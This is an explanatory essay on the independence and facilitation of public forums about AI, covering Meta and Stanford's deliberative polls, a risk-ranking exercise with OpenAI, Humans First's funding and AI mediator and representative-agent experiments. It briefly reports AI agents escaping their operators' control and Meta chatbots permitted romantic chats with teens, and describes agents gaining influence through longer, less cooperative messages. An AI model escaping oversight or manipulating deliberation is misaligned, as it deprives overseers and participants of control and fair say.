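Even a forum whose members perfectly represent the town can reach a conclusion that someone else settled in advance, because the organisers write the question and invite the speakers. A forum is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in the result controls those choices. Independence has five parts, and a forum can have some and lack others.

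1. Who pays. A sponsor rarely needs to give orders. An organiser who hopes for a second contract may drop a question the sponsor would dislike without anyone asking.
2. Who words the question. Members seldom answer a question that nobody has put to them. If a city asks how it should use facial recognition, they are unlikely to recommend doing without it.
3. Who picks the speakers and the reading. If three speakers out of four expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys, most members will probably go home expecting the same, even if every speaker was honest.
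4. Who writes the report. After two days of talk, a writer could say that members were uneasy about an idea or that they were open to it with safeguards, and both might be true.
5. Who may publish it. If a company runs ten forums and publishes the four that suit it, each of the four may be sound, but the public still gets a false picture.

The writing and publishing happen after the meeting, but a contract usually settles beforehand who will do them.

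### One question worded three ways

Suppose a forum is going to discuss AI agents.

| Wording | What it takes for granted | What members will probably produce |
|---|---|---|
| What controls would make you comfortable with an AI agent that handles your money? | People will use such agents | A list of controls |
| Should the law let companies release AI agents that they may be unable to stop? | The companies may lose control | A large vote against |
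| Under what conditions, if any, should the law let companies release AI agents that act without a person's approval? | Somebody can set and enforce conditions | Conditions, a ban or a split |

An AI company might prefer to ask about comfort, and a campaigner about agents that nobody can stop. Each could then truthfully report what the members said. The wording with "if any" isn't perfectly neutral, because it doesn't mention what people would lose if agents were unavailable. But someone who wants a ban and someone who wants no rules can both answer the question. Organisers can check a draft by showing it to one person from each side and asking whether it leaves room for their position.

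In 2016 the South Australian government asked a citizens' jury of about 350 people under what circumstances, if any, the state could store other countries' nuclear waste. An official inquiry had recommended pursuing the idea, which was expected to bring in a large income. Two-thirds of the jurors rejected it under any circumstances, and the government later dropped the plan. The words "if any" allowed for that answer. If the government had asked only how to spend the income, the jurors would have had no natural way to reject the plan.

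### Meta's forums on generative AI

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has paid for a series of large forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll in October 2023 on the principles that should guide chatbots. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The organisers invited 3,974 of those who were interested, and 1,545 took part in a weekend of online discussion. Another 1,108 people formed a control group that answered the same questionnaires without the discussion. The Belgian and Swiss panels had no control group, so Meta's forum is better evidence of how deliberation affects people's opinions.

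Meta's forum was only partly independent. Meta chose the countries, all of which have many Meta users. According to Democracy Technologies, whose reporter watched the discussions, Meta's teams set the topics with Stanford. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. The Stanford researchers wrote the report and published detailed tables, including results that Meta might have preferred to leave out.

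Members were advising on the design of a product that Meta had already decided to build. They rated 38 proposals on questions such as which sources a chatbot should use, how human it should seem and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, a public page about the event, listed misuse, worker displacement and human dependency among the technology's risks. None of the proposals dealt with job losses or criminal use of AI, and dependency came up only indirectly, in the proposals on humanlike chatbots. No proposal covered loss of control or whether companies were releasing chatbots too fast.

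The proposals on memory show how much depends on which result a sponsor quotes. After the discussions, these percentages of members were in favour:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 30.2 | 24.7 | 37.9 | 34.0 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed | 77.6 | 74.4 | 84.4 | 74.5 |
| Use them if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 83.4 | 81.4 | 87.8 | 78.0 |
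| Prioritise standard responses that don't rely on user data | 61.2 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 64.6 |

The proposals describe different policies, so the large gaps in support between them are reasonable. But in every country, a majority favoured using people's past conversations with their knowledge, and a majority also favoured prioritising responses that don't rely on their data. In Germany, support for the two proposals was 74.4 and 57.0 per cent, which adds up to 131.4, so at least 31 per cent of members must have favoured both. The overlap was larger elsewhere. Members rated each proposal separately, so nobody had to choose between them.

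Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, reports an "overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations as long as users know. That is accurate, but Meta doesn't mention the majorities for standard responses. It credits the forum with influencing notifications to users, its approach to chatbot memory and a more neutral default style for its AI agents. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta would have done the same without the forum, and chatbot memory also suits its business, which makes money by knowing users well.

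A harder test is a finding that didn't suit the company. Between 73 and 78 per cent of members in each country wanted chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, not romance. Nearly two years later, a Reuters investigation, republished by RNZ (2025), found that Meta's policies treated romantic overtures as a feature of AI products open to users aged 13 and over. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the same investigation, adds that Meta confirmed the internal policy document was authentic, removed the passages on romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them, and called them erroneous.

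The forum's proposals on romance didn't single out children, and 64 per cent of the Brazilian members thought users should be free to interact with chatbots in any legal way. Meta had also never promised to follow the results. Still, this is the clearest known case where its products departed from what most members wanted, and Meta's account of how it used the forum doesn't mention it.

Two later forums also dealt with products. In October 2024 Meta and Stanford consulted 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents, but summarised the results differently. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that the public in these countries broadly supported "a vision for personalized AI". Stanford CDDRL's research brief, *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, puts more weight on members' preference for choosing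 what an agent remembers over accepting a default. Both summaries fit the data, but a product manager who read only Meta's would probably build something different from one who read Stanford's. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) has since reported on a forum about wearable AI, such as smart glasses, where members weighed the trade-offs of sharing data.

### The industry-wide forum on AI agents

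In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought several companies into one deliberative poll of 503 people from the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Outsiders had more influence on the evidence than on the agenda. Non-profits and academics vetted the briefing materials, and some also answered members' questions. But according to the lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the aim was to get feedback on questions the industry was already considering as it developed AI agents.

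Members favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Members could answer the first by saying that agents should hardly be used at all, but the second assumes that agents have some value. Neither the guiding questions nor the main findings cover agents that get out of their operators' control, as OpenAI's did the following summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not partners in the forum.

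None of the companies has named a product that it changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said that the discussions underlined the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already the company's priorities. It's hard to learn much from a forum whose results a company welcomes as confirmation. The requirement for approval was a specific finding, though, and anyone could test whether an agent from one of the six companies makes a payment without asking.

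### Which risks to put first: the 2023 exercise with OpenAI

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about technology, asked about risk much more directly. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) covers two weeks in June 2023, when 1,000 Americans, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region, completed a sentence about AI and public safety. The prompt ended with the words "I want to make sure". Participants chose between pairs of statements on a website and could add their own. They had no discussion at this stage, so it was closer to an opinion poll than a deliberative forum. Six volunteers then joined a round table with OpenAI.

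After moderation there were 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants. The five most popular all came from participants. The top one was about the need for people to understand AI fully and the danger of over-reliance on it, and the next was about the need for sufficient regulation. A group of ten statements about advanced AI covered risks including loss of control, such as systems "taking over". This group ranked sixth of 15 by average score, behind misuse and the accuracy of answers but ahead of effects on society and the economy.

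The organisers decided in advance to remove statements they couldn't act on. One removed statement said that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". They kept a statement in favour of scrapping regulations and letting the technology "run wild", which came last. Participants therefore never got to vote on the most restrictive position, though they could vote down the most permissive one. The reason for the removal is also doubtful, since a company can act on the removed statement by stopping, however unlikely that is.

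The opening words, "I want to make sure…", may also have affected the results, because a sentence that starts this way is easier to finish with a safeguard than with a danger. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk, but opening with "What worries me most is…" might have produced a different ranking.

OpenAI did not pay for the project, which lists foundations and other grant-makers as its funders. But the organisers had other ties to the industry. An OpenAI event page shows that Divya Siddarth, one of the Collective Intelligence Project's two directors, also worked for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

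OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which only required it to attend the round table and respond to the report. It did both. In its reply, it agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to work it was already doing. The report made six recommendations, including sharing data on how people really use OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI didn't go through them and say which it would adopt.

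### The charge of participation-washing

In a 2020 paper on machine learning, the sociologist Mona Sloane and three co-authors warned against "participation-washing", because involving the public can become exploitative and extractive. A company can use people's time and knowledge to improve its product and reputation while giving them no lasting say. They distinguished this kind of short consultation from participation as a matter of justice, which depends on long relationships and shared power.

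Applied to forums, the charge is that the sponsor asks only questions whose answers it can accept and promises nothing, then cites the event as proof that it listens. Canning Malkin, a researcher on citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that governments fit deliberation to their own political needs, so "a ceiling has been set" on it before anyone selects the experts and members. The outlet's reporter thought the problem was more complex with companies, which are not accountable to the public as governments are. In 2023 Meta had not agreed to any specific follow-up, and some of the members the reporter watched were confused about why Meta was consulting them.

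The organisers have several replies. Kris Rose, who led Meta's work on the forums, told Democracy Technologies that doubts about follow-up were fair but that the commitment was "very real". Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the forum as a complement to expert advice, which is a more modest claim than sharing power. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped to run it, argues that such forums are feasible and produce informed discussion and concrete recommendations. That may well be true, but critics can accept that the members deliberated well and still object that the company kept every decision for itself.

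The changes the organisers have made since are a better answer. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* lists them: Meta would publish more about how it used the results, the lab would hold calls with members of every forum since 2022, and independent researchers would evaluate the data. One result is Meta's page on the 2023 forum, which gives outsiders more to criticise.

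People who work with companies also argue that the realistic alternative is often no public input at all. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* argues that, by default, a small share of the people affected by AI will make the decisions about it. On that view, a forum with a narrow question is better than none. The Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), from the group that provided the website for the OpenAI exercise, adds that participants expanded the experts' agenda. The top five statements support this claim and are good evidence that participants don't always stay within a sponsor's framing.

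Comparing a narrow forum with no forum makes sense only if the forum doesn't replace something stronger. Participants in the OpenAI exercise ranked regulation second of 136, and a company can't regulate itself in the sense they probably meant. A narrow forum could do harm if legislators came to think that forums had already given the public its say, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

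The evidence supports the critics on agenda and follow-up. None of the three sponsors has documented making a costly decision because members asked for it. The charge is much weaker when applied to the organisers' conduct, since they recruited carefully, invited outside scrutiny and published results that their critics can use.

### Applying the same test to campaigners

Judged on the same five parts, campaigners are often less independent than companies. The Future of Life Institute chose the guests in New Orleans, asked them for a declaration and paid for the survey that supported it. The AI Safety Awareness Project writes the titles and facilitation guides for its library discussions. Even a group with no financial stake, such as the peace group with its reading list, has to decide whose arguments members will read.

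Humans First is the most disputed case. Opponents call it "astroturf", a campaign that wealthy interests have disguised as a grassroots movement. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the best-documented account. In January 2026 two people from the Center for AI Safety, its managing director Oliver Zhang and an associate, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First. Transformer cites NBC News reporting that the center "incubated" the group and gave it an initial loan, to be repaid from donations. Between November 2022 and early 2024, the center had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, whose money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving and also funds Transformer.

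The center was also involved in staffing. Brendan Steinhauser, a former organiser in the conservative Tea Party movement, said members of the center had asked him, among others, who could lead the group's conservative half. He recommended Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the 6 January 2021 rally in Washington that preceded the attack on the Capitol. She became chair in April, when the group dropped its cross-party model. Several people it then hired had worked on Donald Trump's campaigns.

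Kremer rejects the charge. She told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not donated to the center for several years and that the group was already separate when she joined. She has also said that she hadn't heard of effective altruism until a few months earlier. She explained the end of the cross-party model by saying that left and right talk to their supporters differently, and that formal ties between them would lose her the trust of her own side.

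Her denial about Moskovitz may be literally true, since nobody has shown that his money paid for the loan. But she told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid it, and she declined to give the amount. A group that owes its start-up money to an AI safety organisation isn't fully separate from it, and publishing the loan agreement would settle much of the argument. Some critics have interests of their own. For example, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's firm backs a political fund, and that fund's advocacy arm has attacked Kremer.

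The funding does not show that the supporters' opinions are insincere. At a protest in New Jersey that Humans First co-hosted, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people opposing a local data centre. Those who spoke to the reporter had varied politics, knew little about Humans First beyond its name, and had their own reasons for being there. But turnout at a rally does not show what the public would conclude after hearing both sides.

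### Safeguards for balance

Organisers can protect a forum most directly by giving people who disagree joint control over its question and evidence. On AI risk, an oversight board might include an engineer from an AI company, a union official, a researcher who wants to halt advanced AI and another who thinks the danger is exaggerated. The board would approve the wording, the reading and the list of speakers, and would publish any objection it couldn't resolve. The vetting of the industry-wide forum partly met this standard, but none of the organisations Stanford named campaigns against AI agents. Reviewers who broadly agree can catch factual errors but all miss the same omission.

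Opposed board members can also block each other's choices. If the researcher who favours a halt and the company engineer can each veto a speaker, they may approve only people with nothing definite to say. Giving each side a fixed number of speakers avoids this, because neither side then needs the other's permission.

Publishing the materials lets outsiders check whether they are balanced. In 2007 the British government consulted about a thousand people at day-long meetings on whether to allow new nuclear power stations. Greenpeace complained about the information participants received, and in 2008 the market-research industry's standards body ruled that some of it had been misleading or unbalanced enough to risk steering them towards an answer. The government had already decided to allow new stations before the ruling. Organisers would do better to publish the materials a few weeks before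 the meeting, while there is still time to correct them.

Members' right to call witnesses guards against gaps in the evidence that neither the organisers nor the board noticed. The South Australian jurors helped choose their witnesses, and they later rejected a plan that the official inquiry had favoured. That is encouraging, though the open question may have mattered as much. Members can't make much use of this right if they don't know whom to ask for. A forum could give them a list of people each side on the board would have liked to invite, and keep an afternoon free for the witnesses they choose.

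Evidence that these safeguards work comes from single cases, because nobody seems to have run matched forums with and without them. Meta's forum provides a little evidence. Members read arguments for and against each proposal in materials that the advisory committee had vetted, and they turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, a practice that would have been convenient for Meta. Their average rating of it fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points more than the control group's on a ten-point scale in Brazil, Spain and the United States. Meta's funding didn't prevent that result, although Meta had also helped to decide that members would discuss memory and not, for example, whether the company should slow down.

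Safeguards for payment and publication cost almost nothing. The sponsor can pay the full sum before the first meeting, and the contract can give the organisers the right to publish everything by a fixed date, whatever the members conclude. The sponsor can also agree to answer each recommendation in writing with a yes, a no or a reason for delay. If a company refuses these terms, prospective members can consider that when deciding whether to take part.

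## Rules and facilitation inside the room

Two forums with the same members, question and briefing can reach different conclusions if one chair asks for a show of hands after ten minutes and the other asks everyone to write down an answer first. Researchers have tested several such procedures, but rarely on AI questions and rarely one at a time.

### Moderators and ground rules

The best evidence for moderation is on group polarisation. In 2012 researchers in Finland tested whether like-minded people would still become more extreme if they met under the conditions of a mini-public. They sent 14 questions on immigration to 12,000 randomly chosen adults around Turku and combined each person's answers into a score from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive). They left out people near the middle and brought 207 of the others together for a day in groups of about eight. Some groups had only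 restrictive members, some had only permissive members, and some had four of each. All heard the same factual briefing, and every group had a trained moderator and written rules about respecting others, giving reasons and staying open to other views.

Members with restrictive views on immigration became more permissive even when they met only one another. Their average rose by 0.67 points on the day, from 5.05, and had reached 6.15 three weeks later. Restrictive members of mixed groups moved further, from 4.33 to 6.12. The permissive groups became slightly more permissive, and only the members whose scores on an immigration quiz did not improve polarised. Average quiz scores rose from 43 to 63 per cent, by similar amounts in like-minded and mixed groups.

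The meeting itself explains less of this shift than it appears to, because restrictive people in a control group who only filled in the questionnaires also moved 0.49 points towards the permissive end. The people who did meet were strangers and met only once, so the result may not carry over to a peace group whose members have agreed with one another for years.

Every group in the immigration experiment had a moderator, so the experiment couldn't show how much the moderator mattered. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Samtal om svenskan*. They sorted Finnish speakers by their attitude to the status of Swedish, Finland's other national language, and analysed 187 people who talked for two hours with others on the same side. Half of the groups had ground rules and a moderator who enforced them, while in the other half the moderator only watched.

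| Average change on a 0–14 scale | Rules and active moderator | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents of Swedish (starting at 4.15) | +0.32 | −0.25 |
| Supporters of Swedish (starting at about 10.2) | −0.03 | +0.37 |
| Movement towards the camp's own extreme, both camps | −0.16 | +0.31 |

Without rules, both camps became more extreme, though the opponents' shift alone was small enough to be due to chance. The two kinds of group differed by 0.47 points, or about 3 per cent of the scale, a modest effect but one that came from a single evening's worth of discussion. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), which seems to report the same experiment, reached the same conclusion. Neither paper separates the effect of the rules from that of the moderator, so an organiser who can afford only a printed list of rules doesn't know how much of the benefit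 to expect.

Discussion may also moderate people for other reasons. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 people in like-minded or mixed groups divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Talking consistently moved them towards a fair division. People have familiar standards of fairness for sharing money, but they may not have such standards for questions about AI agents.

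The largest body of evidence comes from deliberative polls. Researchers, including the format's inventor, pooled 21 polls in which 5,736 people had talked in 372 small groups. They compared opinions before and after the discussions on 139 issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs. They looked for the distortions of polarisation, homogenisation (members' opinions drawing closer together) and domination (the group moving towards the opinions its male, better-educated or richer members started with).

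| Distortion | Share of cases where it occurred | Average size on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | Spread of opinion fell by 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | Groups moved 0.022 towards the middle |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the trait | Between −0.015 and +0.008 |

If discussion had no tendency either way, each distortion would occur in about half the cases. The average movement towards the middle is slightly less than if five members of a group of twenty each shifted by a tenth of the scale. Members changed their minds by 0.2 on average, but not in the directions critics of deliberation fear.

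The researchers credit three features of the format: members don't have to reach a joint decision, moderators discourage shows of hands, and a lottery mixes the groups. Every poll had all three, so the study can't show whether these features made the difference. Its small shift to the middle is also weak evidence, because the Finnish control group drifted inwards by 0.035 of the scale without any discussion. However, the Finnish researchers had picked people with strong views, who had more room to drift. The safest conclusion is that moderated groups with mixed membership don't usually polarise. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) adds that people selectively adopt well-reasoned arguments after deliberation, and that standard measures of polarisation may miss the resulting changes.

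### Who speaks, and how the group decides

Opinions can stay balanced while a few people do most of the talking. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, measured speaking time among 470 people in 94 groups of five, using a separate audio track for each person. An equal share would have been 20 per cent. Each group chose a principle for sharing out money that its members would earn later in the session. The researchers varied the number of women in each group from none to five and had each group decide by either majority or unanimous vote, without a moderator.

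| Women in the group | Majority rule: average man | Majority rule: average woman | Unanimity: average man | Unanimity: average woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke for about 60 per cent as long as the average man in her group, and women spoke as much as men only when there were four of them. Requiring unanimity closed most of the gap for a lone woman, probably because the men needed her vote, but it also helped a lone man, who took almost 29 per cent of the time in a group with four women. Each combination of voting rule and gender mix had between six and ten groups, so the individual figures are rough, and all the participants were white Americans.

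Speaking time matters because members who spoke more were more likely to be named the most influential person in the group. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, also found that when women were few and groups decided by majority rule, the interruptions women received were more often negative than positive, and both the women and others saw them as less influential.

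Requiring unanimous decisions because a forum has few women would be risky, because in one groupthink experiment, groups that needed unanimity chose worse than groups that didn't. A moderator who calls on people in turn deals with unequal speaking time more directly. In one study of deliberative polls, which have moderators and no joint decision, advantaged and disadvantaged members spoke for about equally long. This is consistent with moderation helping, but the study didn't compare moderated groups with unmoderated ones.

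### Private answers, then small groups

Having participants write down their answers before discussion helps prevent information cascades, because each person then has a view of their own to report. A moderator can do little about a cascade once the first speakers have announced their conclusions. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time when they answered aloud, and much less often when they wrote their answers privately.

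Dividing people into separate small groups also limits the damage, since an early mistake can spread only within one group. In the game with the box of balls, splitting the 25 players into five lines of five and taking the majority of the five final announcements would cut the chance of a wrong answer from about 20 per cent to about 8 per cent.

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with 5,180 people at a live event. A speaker on stage asked them eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower.

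1. Everyone wrote down an estimate, with 20 seconds for each question.
2. People formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions.
3. Everyone answered all eight questions again on their own.

The average of four group answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. One or two group answers were no better than the separate first estimates of the same number of people, so the benefit came from combining several discussions. Discussion also cut individuals' error by 31 per cent. Answering a question twice without discussing it improved the crowd's average by less than 3 per cent.

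The groups' agreed answers were more accurate than those produced by seven simple rules for combining members' first estimates, including taking the average, taking the median and following the most confident member. In a later laboratory version with 100 people, participants rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" highest as a description of what they had done. Answers converged within each group but moved further apart between groups, which Navajas and colleagues compare to polarisation. This did no harm here, because different groups erred in different directions and averaging their answers removed much of the error.

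The method suits questions with a correct answer, such as how many local jobs involve work that AI can already do. Small groups are still useful for questions of value, because when they reach different conclusions, the full meeting can try to explain why.

### Dissent and facts that one person holds

Groups often try to prevent groupthink by appointing a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the group regardless of their own view. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared appointed advocates with people who really disagreed. Groups with a real dissenter produced more original thoughts and better solutions. An appointed advocate could lead members to think of more arguments for the view they already held. People can see that the advocate is playing a part, so they have less reason to wonder whether the objection is true.

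A forum on AI risk can therefore gain more from finding the disagreement it already has than from staging one. A moderator can read members' private notes during a break, report, for example, that two people had serious doubts, and ask whether either would like to explain. If nobody disagrees, the organiser can bring in the strongest published argument for the missing side, preferably presented by someone who believes it. A pretend objection is probably better than none, but Nemeth's results suggest using one only as a last resort.

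Hidden profiles need a different remedy, because a member who knows something the others don't may not realize that they don't know it. In an experiment by Garold Stasser and two colleagues, groups of three discussed a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. Groups brought up more of those clues when the researchers had told everyone which member knew more about each suspect. A moderator can do the same by introducing members by their experience, such as having processed insurance claims with an AI system or cared for a parent who fell for a cloned voice. Asking "What do you know about this that the rest of us probably don't?" is also more likely to bring out such facts than asking "What do you think?"

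### Mapping opinions online

Opinion mapping lets far more people take part. On the website Polis, participants write short statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. The software then groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support across them. vTaiwan, a Taiwanese digital democracy community, has long used Polis to bring public opinion into lawmaking.

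*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports on one of ten experiments in public input that OpenAI funded in 2023. vTaiwan ran it with Chatham House, a British think tank, and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. An open international group of 528 people voted on priorities for governing AI. Of their 389 statements, 307 reached at least 70 per cent agreement, and 171 reached at least 90 per cent.

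The figure doesn't show that the public largely agrees about AI. Participants found the exercise through social media, professional contacts and newsletters, including one from an effective altruism group in London. About half worked in or around AI, half lived in Britain and 65 per cent were men. Only some participants voted on each statement. For example, the statement that people need education about the benefits and limits of generative AI got 77 votes in favour and 3 against.

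That statement is also too easy to agree with, because hardly anyone opposes education, transparency or the sharing of benefits until somebody has to give something up for them. The project also asked two other groups the narrower question of whether AI should answer differently in different cultures on subjects such as women's rights.

| Group and question | Statements | At least 70% agreement |
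|---|---|---|
| International group, priorities for AI | 389 | 307 (79%) |
| Youth group, AI and local culture | 51 | 2 (4%) |
| Taiwanese group, AI and local culture | 75 | 43 (57%) |

The youth group split by 144 votes to 106 on a proposal that ChatGPT should reflect local traditions in very religious countries. Devine and colleagues conclude that consensus on broad questions may break down on narrower ones. The youth results fit that conclusion, but the Taiwanese group agreed far more often on the same question, so who is in a group and how its statements are worded evidently also matter.

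An average can also hide a united minority. A statement passes the 70 per cent mark if three-quarters of participants accept it, even if the remaining quarter share one outlook and all reject it. Polis helps because it reports support group by group, and an organiser should publish those results along with the total.

Only the Taiwanese part of the project added a face-to-face meeting, with around 40 people. Polis is probably most useful as preparation for such a meeting. An organiser could run it for two weeks, then have the meeting discuss only the statements that divided people.

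### AI as a mediator

Other researchers have used AI to draft statements that a group might agree on. In the "Habermas Machine" experiment, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, a language model acted as mediator. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public discussion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several of the system's developers, explains how it works.

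1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots and picks the winner by a ranked-choice method.
5. Members criticise the winning statement in writing, the system produces revised versions, and members vote on them.

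The AI mediation study had 5,734 participants in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), and one question took about 15 minutes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in just over 56 per cent of cases, a real but modest margin over chance. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The statements revised after the round of criticism gave minority views more weight than their numbers warranted.

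Turning rankings into a winner involves a moral choice. Suppose five people would score statement X at 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and statement Y at 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. X has the higher average, 7.4 against 6.8, and would also win a ranked vote. A rule that protects the least satisfied member would choose Y. An earlier version of the system tried both kinds of scoring rule. A forum that uses such a tool should choose its rule before anyone sees the statements.

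Critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises the philosopher Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, and that optimising for agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. A statement about loss of control over AI that everyone can accept might leave out the disagreement that officials most need to hear about. Members of the experimental groups also wrote to a machine and read its replies instead of talking to one another, so the result is weak evidence of what an AI mediator would add to a meeting.

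Trust in AI facilitation is a bigger problem for forums on AI risk than for most others. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study, in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of the technology. Announcing an AI mediator would therefore tend to deter sceptics from joining a forum on AI risk, and its members might reasonably ask whether a system built by an AI company should summarise their complaints about AI companies. Using software only to transcribe the discussion and having a person write the summary avoids most of these problems.

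### AI agents that stand in for people

With an AI mediator, people still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies limited human attention as the main obstacle to scale and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this idea on AI safety policy in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Their 746 American participants divided an imaginary budget among four priorities on a subject such as AI and privacy, and each went through three procedures in random order.

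| Procedure | What the participant does | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argues in person with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| AI representative | Gives an interview to an agent, which then argues for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gives an interview to one AI, which decides alone | 6.1 |

People preferred to speak for themselves, but they rated the representative almost as fair as speaking for themselves. Participants split evenly when asked to compare representatives with a discussion among humans, but they were imagining that discussion, since nobody in the experiment deliberated with other humans.

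The more worrying results come from 5,947 simulated discussions among agents alone. An agent got a final budget closer to the wishes of the person it represented when that person had told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Agents that spoke later or were built on one company's model also had more influence. Agents that wrote longer messages had an advantage even though the designers had given every agent one message per round and no visible age or sex, partly to prevent the inequalities that Karpowitz and colleagues measured. About 80 per cent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

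When the agents had to write a policy in words instead of dividing a budget, they agreed at the earliest opportunity in every discussion. If a human group did this, an observer would suspect that its members weren't pressing their objections. Anthis and colleagues suggest using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it, for instance on subjects too numerous or too confidential for public meetings. Even then, the person represented doesn't hear the other side's reasons as they arise and can't reconsider halfway through. A company could use agents to learn more about what people want, but agents are a poor substitute for a forum meant to improve its members' own judgement.

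### A two-hour session for twelve people

The following plan uses the procedures with the best evidence and needs no special software. It takes up the question about AI agents from the discussion of wording: under what conditions, if any, should the law let companies release AI agents that act without a person's approval? The National Issues Forums Institute's *Introduction to Deliberative Framing* (2025) advises organisers to interview a wide range of people about their concerns and group them into three or four approaches. A one-page briefing on AI agents could offer three.

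- Require a person's approval for any action that involves money, health or legal rights. This keeps someone responsible, but people may soon approve everything without reading it.
- Let agents act freely and make companies pay for the harm they cause. This allows useful products, but the victims are harmed first and paid later.
- Forbid release until companies can show that they can stop the agent. This guards against the worst outcomes, but people who would benefit, such as someone who can't fill in online forms, have to wait.

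The members get the briefing a week before the meeting.

| Minutes | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Everyone writes, in private, a score from 0 to 10 for each approach, their reasons, and one relevant thing they know from work or life. | People have views of their own before anybody speaks, and the notes make a later comparison possible. |
| 10–20 | The moderator reads out the rules (give reasons, let others finish, ask before objecting) and gives no opinion. | Rules and moderation limited polarisation in Finland, and a leader's early preference narrows discussion. |
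| 20–40 | Each member has 90 seconds to share the thing they know, but not their scores. | Facts held by one person come out, everyone speaks early, and nobody can copy a conclusion. |
| 40–55 | Members question two guests who disagree, or check the briefing's claims against its sources. | Members hear reasons on more than one side. |
| 55–80 | Three groups of four, in separate corners, write the conditions they would set, if any. | A mistake in one group doesn't spread to the others. |
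| 80–90 | All three groups put up their lists at the same moment. | No group adjusts its list to match the first. |
| 90–108 | Everyone discusses where the lists differ. The moderator invites doubts from the opening notes. | Real dissent does more than an appointed devil's advocate. |
| 108–115 | Everyone scores the approaches again in private, with reasons. | Members can disagree without a public vote, and changes become visible. |
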